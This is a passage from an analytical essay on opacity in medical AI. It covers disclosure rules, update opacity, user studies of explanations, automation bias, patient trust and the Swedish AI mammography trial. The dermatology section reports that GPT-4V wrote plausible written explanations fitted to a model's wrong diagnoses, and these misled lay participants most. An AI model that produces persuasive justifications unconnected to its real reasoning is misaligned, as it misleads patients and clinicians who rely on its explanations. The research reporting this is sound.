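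The FDA could ask for training data and code, which Rai's research suggests it was not doing as of 2020. It could also offer companies a quicker route to market if they agreed to publish their data after a fixed period. Jacob Sherkow and Christopher Scott, who study a similar problem in gene therapy, argue that the law bars the agency from releasing confidential business information and that its culture discourages disclosure. Price and Rai dispute the legal point but concede that the politics would be hard.

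Buyers may be able to act soonest because they can make disclosure a condition of payment without waiting for a new law. Price and Rai focus on insurers, particularly Medicare, the American public programme for older people, because private insurers often follow its lead. Hospitals could make the same demand, but many do not check the products they already have. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their models. A hospital that gets its patient records system and its sepsis model from the same company is also in a weak position to bargain.

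### Update opacity

Even if a hospital obtains full documentation, the documentation may soon be out of date. A model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and record systems change, so makers retrain it. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Hatherley (2025) argues that this creates a further kind of opacity, which he calls update opacity. Experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

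Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters three findings into a model and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect, enters the same findings and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be the worse one, because an update that improves a model on average can make it worse for some patients. Two hospitals' copies of a model can also give different diagnoses at the same time if each hospital trains its copy on local data, as Epic now advises. A doctor who works at both hospitals may not realize that she is using two different models.

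Doctors learn from experience when to trust a tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which people working with a model performed substantially worse after an update, until they learned how the new version behaved.

One measure of the problem is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about 930, including only 860 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, and the compatibility score is 860/900, or about 96%. The new version is wrong about the other 40 patients, though the doctor had good reason to expect it to be right about them. If the maker reported only the rise in accuracy, she would not know about these new errors.

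The usual remedies for opacity help less after a model is updated. A saliency map explains only the version that produced it. Makers often don't revise their documentation after an update, and general performance figures don't explain why one patient's result changed. Hatherley suggests short "update cards" listing what changed, but notes that the cards could overload busy doctors and would be impractical for a model that changes every other day.

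Specialists also change their minds, and medical guidelines change every few years. Hatherley still defends holding software to this standard, because a doctor can ask a colleague why her advice has changed. A software update can also alter a very large number of decisions at once.

Makers could remove part of this opacity quite easily by keeping the old version running, so that a hospital could run the same patients' data through both versions and list everyone whose result had changed. For a logistic regression, comparing the two sets of weights would also show why the results changed. For an image network, explaining the changes would be at least as hard as explaining either version alone.

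The FDA now lets makers get advance approval for a plan of specified updates. Almarie and colleagues found such a plan in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A hospital can learn from a plan what kind of change to expect, but not which patients' results the change will affect. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026) reports a proposal that EU law should specify what makers must tell users about changes to an algorithm.

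### What full disclosure would not explain

If the company behind the X-ray network published its training films, code, batch order and weights, a hospital could find out whether the films came from patients like its own and how the radiologists had defined pneumonia. Outside researchers could look for shortcuts, as Zech and colleagues did when they compared films from different hospitals. Besides reducing secrecy, disclosure can therefore help reduce complexity and non-intuitiveness, because it lets more people work on those problems.

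Even with full disclosure, the radiologist would not know why her patient's film scored 0.83. Price and Rai accept that experts with full access to a model, its data and its training may still find it hard to understand. If Epic had published the weights of its original sepsis model, a doctor could have traced any score back to the patient's record. The radiologist could read the X-ray network's weights just as easily, but they would not explain its answer.

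## How clinicians and patients respond to explanations

Suppose the radiologist does get an explanation, in the form of a heat map over the lower right lung beside the network's output of 0.83. Whether the map accurately reflects how the network reached that output is a separate question from whether it helps her make better decisions. Researchers can answer the second question only by testing people.

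### Trust, agreement, correct reliance and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Trust is how far people say they believe the model, usually on a questionnaire.
- Agreement is how often their answers match the model's.
- Correct reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
- Diagnostic accuracy is how often their final answers are right.

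In an invented example, a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 films and gets 80 right.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers overruled (of 20) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies the model | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| A radiologist without an explanation | 72 | 12 | 80% | 84% |
| The same radiologist with one | 78 | 8 | 90% | 86% |

An explanation can make a radiologist more accurate simply because she agrees with the model more often and the model is usually right. She then also catches fewer of the model's mistakes, which a study that reported only her accuracy would miss. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by separately measuring trust, reliance, appropriate reliance and performance in ten sonographers who estimated the age of fetuses from scans.

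### Heat maps and lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported a well-known result in favour of explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Every radiologist saw the model's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The researchers explained how to read the score and warned that the model could make mistakes, but did not say how often it was right.

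| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Films with lesions that radiologists flagged | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the model when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on films with and without lesions, rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, about 10 instead of 14 among the 43 clear films, and the heat maps did not help anyone find more lesions.

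Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment in defence of post-hoc explanations. They quote its general conclusion that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right, but not more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. Both findings held for 48 factory workers who checked circuit boards in a parallel experiment.

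The published rates imply that the model was wrong about only five of the 50 films, so the fall in overruling could easily be due to chance. Overall agreement with the model rose from about 69% to 79%, much as in the invented example. Telling the radiologists how accurate the model was might also have raised agreement, and the experiment cannot show whether a heat map does any better.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that found less benefit. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans with no AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which had partly failed the randomisation test on ECGs. The study is one of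 only eight in the review, about 16%, that the review rates as having a low risk of bias.

### Explanations of a biased model

An explanation should be most useful when a model is systematically wrong, because a doctor who sees a bad reason can reject the answer. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations partly for this reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

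The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They did two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

| Help from the model | Change from the 73.0% baseline |
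|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model.

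This result concerns one kind of explanation, the heat map. A biased network may well rely on a sensible part of the image, so a heat map need not reveal the bias. The researchers did not test a plain warning, such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in older patients". In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that much work remains to develop tools that explain a model's specific decisions in terms clinicians can understand. This implies that at least some of the opacity is contingent.

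### Automation bias

People who follow a biased model often show automation bias, which means using a machine's suggestion as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing the evidence themselves. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The drop in accuracy could be smaller in ordinary practice, where a product that was wrong 30% of the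 time might soon lose its users' trust.

An explanation can weaken automation bias by giving people something to check, but it can also strengthen it. A radiologist who sees only a model's score of 0.83 has to search the film herself. If the model also reports a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, she knows where to look and what to expect. If the film is ambiguous, she may well see the patch, and then feel that she has checked the model's answer when she has only looked for evidence that supports it.

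Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias. They also cite a study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Trust reported on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has informed anyone.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

The largest recent experiments measured how persuasive different explanations are. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked 623 people with no medical background to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma. A model that was right about 10 of the 12 gave its prediction and its confidence. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation.

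With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

| Shown with the prediction | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped the most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm from written explanations, compared with the bare prediction, was statistically significant, but the differences in the first column were not.

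If people reacted the same way to models of any accuracy, the bare prediction would help them on average only when the model was right more than about 63% of the time. The written explanation would do better than the bare prediction once the model's accuracy passed about 58%. A developer judging only by average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation for any model accurate enough to help, even though people do worst with it when the model is wrong.

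The written explanations also had the weakest connection to the model that made the diagnosis. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them to fit the first model's answer. In one case the first model mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. An unusual mole often looks a little uneven, so a lay person who checked would probably have been convinced. Participants favoured written explanations over heat maps and similar photographs even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

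In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Help from the model, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Here the prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

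I̶t̶ may have done, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, whereas the experienced radiologists in the mammogram study started above 80% and fell by 37 percentage points. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they got no case right when the model was wrong. But someone who did not know the answers would also fit that definition, even if they had ignored the model.

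The written explanations had one clear benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask for a second opinion. For lay people, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the model was wrong.

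Each participant either gave an answer before seeing the model's or saw the model's first. The order made no difference to final accuracy, but among doctors given written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's answer first. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

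### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a short statement, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

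Radiologists with the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more than those with the list and 7.2 points more than those with the short statement. Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists spot mistakes. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Match when GPT-4 was right for right reasons | Match when right for wrong reasons | Match when diagnosis and reasons were wrong |
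|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

The last column only partly supports their account. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument resisted wrong diagnoses far better than those who saw the list, but no better than those who saw the short statement. Their advantage over the short-statement group was largest when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, and it is hard to see how checking the reasons could have produced that.

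GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so this group received better advice. The group's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. The format probably matters, but the experiment does not show that radiologists used the reasoning to catch errors.

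Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' advice to make doctors commit to their own judgment first. A hospital may have to choose between getting the most from a good model and protecting its doctors from the errors of a bad one.

### What clinicians say they want

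Clinicians often say they would prefer a model that comes with an explanation. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, all ten participants said they would be more likely to adopt a cancer-staging tool that showed how much each input contributed than one that explained nothing. The study did not measure how well they staged cancers.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures, but the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their usual work. Some clinicians developed their own sense of a system by experimenting with it.

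*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, describes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but not the model. One resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." An intensive-care clinician, by contrast, wanted to see the equation and its weights.

Some professionals in the same review feared that novices would follow recommendations automatically. The mammogram experiment supports this concern, since wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers the most.

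A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or lower it. A fall in trust is a good result if clinicians had trusted the model too much.

### Whether patients would accept a tool nobody can explain

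Two studies of the public that appear in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* seem to contradict each other. The first, by van der Veer and colleagues, used citizens' juries in Britain, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. When jurors had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one for health care, 86% to 92% chose the more accurate one. They leaned toward explainability for uses such as criminal justice.

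The second study, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, was a conjoint survey of dermatology patients. Such surveys present people with products that differ in several ways and estimate how much each characteristic influences their choices. Explainability had a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the weights were 29.5% and 16.0%. In the survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached a decision.

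The jurors knew that choosing an explanation meant accepting more errors, whereas the 41.6% who rejected untraceable systems were answering a question that, as reported, did not mention this trade-off. Conjoint weights also depend on the options offered, because accuracy will seem unimportant if every product is about equally accurate. The juries are the better guide for a hospital choosing between Mirai and the less accurate but more explainable AsymMirai, because the hospital faces the same trade-off.

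Opacity may not be the main thing that puts patients off AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment that offered people a free stress assessment. When told that a person would make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when told that a computer would, although both groups read the same information about accuracy. In another experiment, with 1,762 American adults, describing a doctor as using AI lowered trust and willingness to seek care.

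In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients trusted a doctor working alone the most and a doctor using AI the least. Yet they preferred decisions a doctor made with a conventional risk calculator, and said they would be more likely to act on those than on decisions made with AI. They evidently don't object to calculation itself, but may dislike the label "AI" or assume that a calculator is easier to understand. The survey results don't show which.

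Patients also care about what the AI does. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, patients trusted a decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis while the doctor was still deciding than if it had only supplied analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, as happened in the mammogram experiment.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November 2026 scenario study that compared physicians with patient proxies, people who stood in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produced a result and how. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the man with pneumonia might have gone home if his urea had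 been lower.

That answer describes the score, not the patient's illness, and he could wrongly conclude that lowering his urea would treat his pneumonia. He might understandably like the answer anyway, so satisfaction does not show whether people have understood this difference. The study's reported findings concern preferences, not decisions.

### Preferences compared with performance

People seem to be poor judges of which explanations help them. The three groups in Spitzer and colleagues' study found GPT-4's advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, doctors became significantly more confident only with heat maps and written explanations, but the prediction alone improved their accuracy at least as much.

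*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Clinicians using a decision-support system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was not. They tended to be more confident with the system than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was correct.

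A hospital that chooses a product by asking its doctors which explanations they like could end up buying the one with the most reassuring explanations. It would learn more by giving the doctors cases that the model is known to get wrong and counting how many errors they catch with and without the explanation. Five wrong answers out of 50 are too few for this test to be informative.

Surveys are still the right method for some questions. For example, a test of accuracy cannot settle whether a patient is entitled to an explanation that will not change the treatment, because that is a question about values.

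### What participants did not know about the opacity

Participants in these studies do not appear to have been told whether the model's opacity was contingent or irreducible. The dermatology patients considered a system that neither they nor their doctor could trace. That description fits both a logistic regression that a company keeps secret and a network that its own developers cannot explain.

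The jurors' choice came closest, because it presented a tradeoff between accuracy and transparency. That tradeoff fairly describes Mirai and AsymMirai, but not the opaque pneumonia models or Epic's original sepsis model, whose opacity did not make them more accurate. The jurors' preference for accuracy is therefore no evidence that the public accepts opacity that doesn't improve accuracy.

The refusals are just as hard to interpret. Some of the 41.6% may have assumed that somebody was withholding an explanation, and might accept a well-tested model if they learned that nobody had one, while others might find the lack of any explanation more alarming.

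Researchers could test whether people's willingness to accept an opaque model depends on why it is opaque. They would describe the same model, with the same accuracy, to three groups. They would tell one group that the manufacturer keeps the workings secret, tell another that specialists have tried and failed to explain them, and give the third no reason. If the second group were much more willing to accept the model, manufacturers would have a commercial motive to call their products unexplainable, and regulators would have more reason to ask for proof.

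## Whether good trial results justify using an opaque tool

Explanations often do little to help doctors catch a model's mistakes, and some opaque tools have done well in large trials. Perhaps a hospital should therefore judge a tool only by whether it works, without asking how, as doctors already do with many drugs.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London thinks transparency rarely justifies a loss of accuracy, and he bases his case on the history of medicine. His examples include aspirin and lithium. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, but researchers still cannot explain why it works. Chan (2023) accepts this in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, while arguing against London. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*,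 give the older example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy. An early trial showed that it worked, although nobody knew why.

London adds that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Pierce and colleagues describe a similar mistake with dopamine. Because it increases urine flow, doctors gave it to patients to protect their kidneys, until trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

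London therefore wants regulators to treat models much like drugs, limiting each one to the specific tasks it has been tested for. He thinks the pneumonia models were correct to rate patients with asthma as low-risk, because these patients did die less often with the care they usually received. In his view, the mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different task, deciding who needed that care.

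This describes the problem fairly, but the researchers found it by reading a transparent model's rules. A trial that sent home patients rated low-risk might have found it too, but by harming participants with asthma.

### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this attitude into a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A run of correct doses is not enough, because a bad program can be lucky. The doctor also needs evidence that the program is likely to get the next doses right, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

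- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's calculations with known solutions and its results with real data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- **A track record.** Earlier uses of the program and its methods have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the program and its results are sound.

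Durán and Jongsma also warn that a tool that is reliable in one place may not be reliable elsewhere. Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

The four kinds of evidence are useful only if somebody collects them, and people can easily misread them. The original Epic Sepsis Model seemed to have a good track record because so many hospitals had adopted it, but it did badly when outsiders tested it.

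Durán and Jongsma object to transparency because a doctor who uses a second program to explain the first needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to an untested saliency map, but it doesn't apply to CURB-65 or the additive pneumonia model, which people can read without a second program. The additive model was also as accurate as competing opaque models, which counts against Durán and Jongsma's suspicion that insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

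They are also inconsistent about whether reliability requires transparency. They say at the start that it does not, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed the conflict and asked for a clearer account.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable output can justify a belief about a patient's risk without settling how to treat the patient. Suppose a model correctly warns that a premature baby has a high risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say that they were putting safety first, so the doctors and parents still have to decide what to do.

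### Why a trial is better evidence than an accuracy test

*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Boris Babic and coauthors, warns against requiring explanations of opaque models. Babic and coauthors want regulators to put more emphasis on clinical trials, "at least for some higher-risk devices", and less on whether anyone can explain the system (quoted in Mayo 2022, *The AI/ML Wars*). They point out that a device's effectiveness depends largely on its users, who may be biased or may distrust algorithms. A trial tests these users along with the model, whereas a test on stored X-rays cannot detect either problem.

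Another reason, according to Véliz and colleagues, is that overtreatment is hard to see. If a model classifies a harmless tumour as dangerous and a surgeon removes it, the patient stays well and the case looks like a success. A randomised trial can reveal the problem, because the group treated without the model will have fewer operations and equally good health. Babic and coauthors set a higher standard than Durán and Jongsma, whose four kinds of evidence do not include a randomised trial.

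Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, supports trials where they are feasible but does not think they make explanation methods useless. A method that cannot show a model is sound may still expose a fault in it, such as bias against a group. Wienholt and colleagues found one such fault when a chest tube showed up on their maps.

Few products have met this higher standard. TechTarget reported that less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices had been tested for clinical benefits, so the comparison with aspirin and lithium does not yet apply to most products on sale.

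### The Swedish mammography trial

One of the best tests of an opaque tool took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system chose whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find cancers.

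The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others are new and fast-growing.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
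| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

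The increase in sensitivity was significant but needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. They also imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11.

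Chance may explain part of this gap, and many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) notes that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but harmless cancers also tend to be small. Gommers and colleagues compared cancers rather than deaths, so the trial cannot show whether finding the extra cancers benefited patients.

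Even so, this is much stronger evidence than most medical AI has. The system also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the same position paper. These results did not require anyone to explain the system's scores.

### New hospitals, new versions and rare patients

The trial tested one system with one group of users. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* lists some of the trial's limits: all the mammograms came from one type of machine, experienced radiologists read them at a single centre, and the trial covered only one round of screening.

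A British study of a different system shows why the setting matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography AI found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 stored mammograms, while the first radiologist to read them found 43.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the score at which the system flagged a mammogram. They could do this without understanding the network, but only because they had checked its behaviour before relying on it.

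Software also changes after a trial. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7, the version used in the Swedish trial, and version 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was more accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.908, but it did not improve on every cancer.

| Cancers given the highest risk score | By version 1.7 | By version 2.1 | By both |
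|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 631 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 66 |

For interval cancers, the totals are almost the same, but the newer version raised 23 to the highest score and lowered 24 others from it. Altogether, the newer version gave the highest score to 697 of the 732 cancers that had received it from version 1.7, a compatibility score of about 95%, counting only cancers.

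Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared. A hospital that buys Transpara because of the trial may therefore get a version the trial did not test. The new version is probably better, but the evidence for that comes from stored images.

Even a trial of this size can miss failures in small groups. A group that made up 1% of the participants would have had about 530 women in each half of the trial and only about four cancers in each half, too few to tell whether the system missed cancers twice as often in that group as in others. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity, which Swedish screening programmes do not routinely collect. They did find the gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density. For extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60%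 without.

### What a trial says about one patient

A trial shows how well a tool works on average, but a patient wants to know whether it is right about her. Pierce and colleagues concede that accuracy justifies using a system for a group of patients but cannot show whether the system is wrong about any one of them.

In breast screening, another test can often fill this gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the trial's interim results, radiologists recalled 22 of every 1,000 women screened with AI, of whom about six had cancer. A recalled woman can have more images and perhaps a biopsy. She will learn much more from these than from an explanation of her risk score. A woman with a clear result gets no such check. If the system wrongly rated her mammogram as low-risk, only one radiologist may have looked at it.

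Trial averages are also a poor guide when a doctor and a tool disagree. If a tool is right for 90% of patients and a doctor for 80%, the doctor might still be right more often in certain disagreements, such as when she recognises an artefact in a scan. Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, describes such a conflict as a stalemate, because the doctor may have no way to check an opaque result that contradicts her own findings. A faithful explanation could break the stalemate. So could a study that counted who was right when they disagreed, which would not require anyone to understand the tool.

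### Failures that nobody notices

*Stop comparing spells* (2026) objects that methods nobody can read will "work until they fail", and that nobody can then diagnose the failure. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that rates uncertain tumours as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. These ratings are accurate while the factory is open. If it closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model's ratings may start to lead to unnecessary surgery for people who live nearby. Someone who knew that the model used postcodes would have known to check it when the factory closed.

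Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a model that never changes can become less accurate, because it relies on local patterns that may change, such as which machine a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

Defenders of opaque tools can reply that hospitals should monitor them. Monitoring catches some failures, as it did in the British study, but may catch them late. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, so a hospital that waited for them would learn of a problem only after many women had received false reassurance. The hospital could see a change in the spread of scores much sooner, but could not tell from it whether the patients had changed or the model had gone wrong.

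People can also investigate an opaque model without reading it. *Stop comparing spells* separates three properties that a method can have independently of one another:

- A person can read the method.
- It reflects a real biological mechanism.
- People can test how it behaves when its inputs change.

CURB-65 has the first property, but a readable score can still rest on a poor predictor. An opaque network can have the third, since a developer could have changed the postcodes in Véliz and colleagues' example and watched the ratings change. The objection is therefore strong against using a model that nobody has investigated, but weaker against one that people have tested in this way and continue to monitor.

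### The doctor's duty to give reasons

Chan's objection would hold even if a tool never failed. He argues that doctors cannot treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. A patient who gets bad news without an explanation may refuse to believe it. Someone with severe side effects may stop taking a drug if the only reason to continue is that a computer recommended it.

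He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque tool as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion herself, as a writer does with a spellchecker. She may also use one if the patient consents and has such a poor outlook that there is little to lose.

Chan rejects the comparison with lithium because a psychiatrist knows why she is prescribing it to a particular patient, even if she doesn't know how it works. She can point to the patient's unstable moods and look up who took part in the trials and how many improved. An opaque model's recommendation gives her little more than a probability.

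This reply works better for some tools than for others. A radiologist who uses Transpara can look up who took part in the Swedish trial and how often screening found their cancers, so she is in much the same position as the psychiatrist. Chan's argument is stronger for a system that recommends a drug for a condition in which nobody has tested it. The doctor would have neither the system's reasons nor a trial to cite, though Chan thinks that such novel suggestions are what make opaque systems attractive.

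Durán and Jongsma think that doctors need to explain what a treatment would mean for the patient, but not the algorithm. In screening, doctors can usually do this. The radiologist can show a recalled woman the suspicious area and tell her what the biopsy found, which are reasons she can understand and question. Giving such reasons is much harder when the model's output is the only evidence, as with a five-year risk score from Mirai. There is nothing to biopsy, and the doctor can say only that women with similar scores developed cancer at a certain rate.

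### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by asking whom an explanation is for. A doctor in a busy intensive-care unit has to classify a patient and act. They say she is justified in using a tool that classifies patients more accurately than anything else available. Future patients need more than accuracy, because medicine improves when researchers understand causes.

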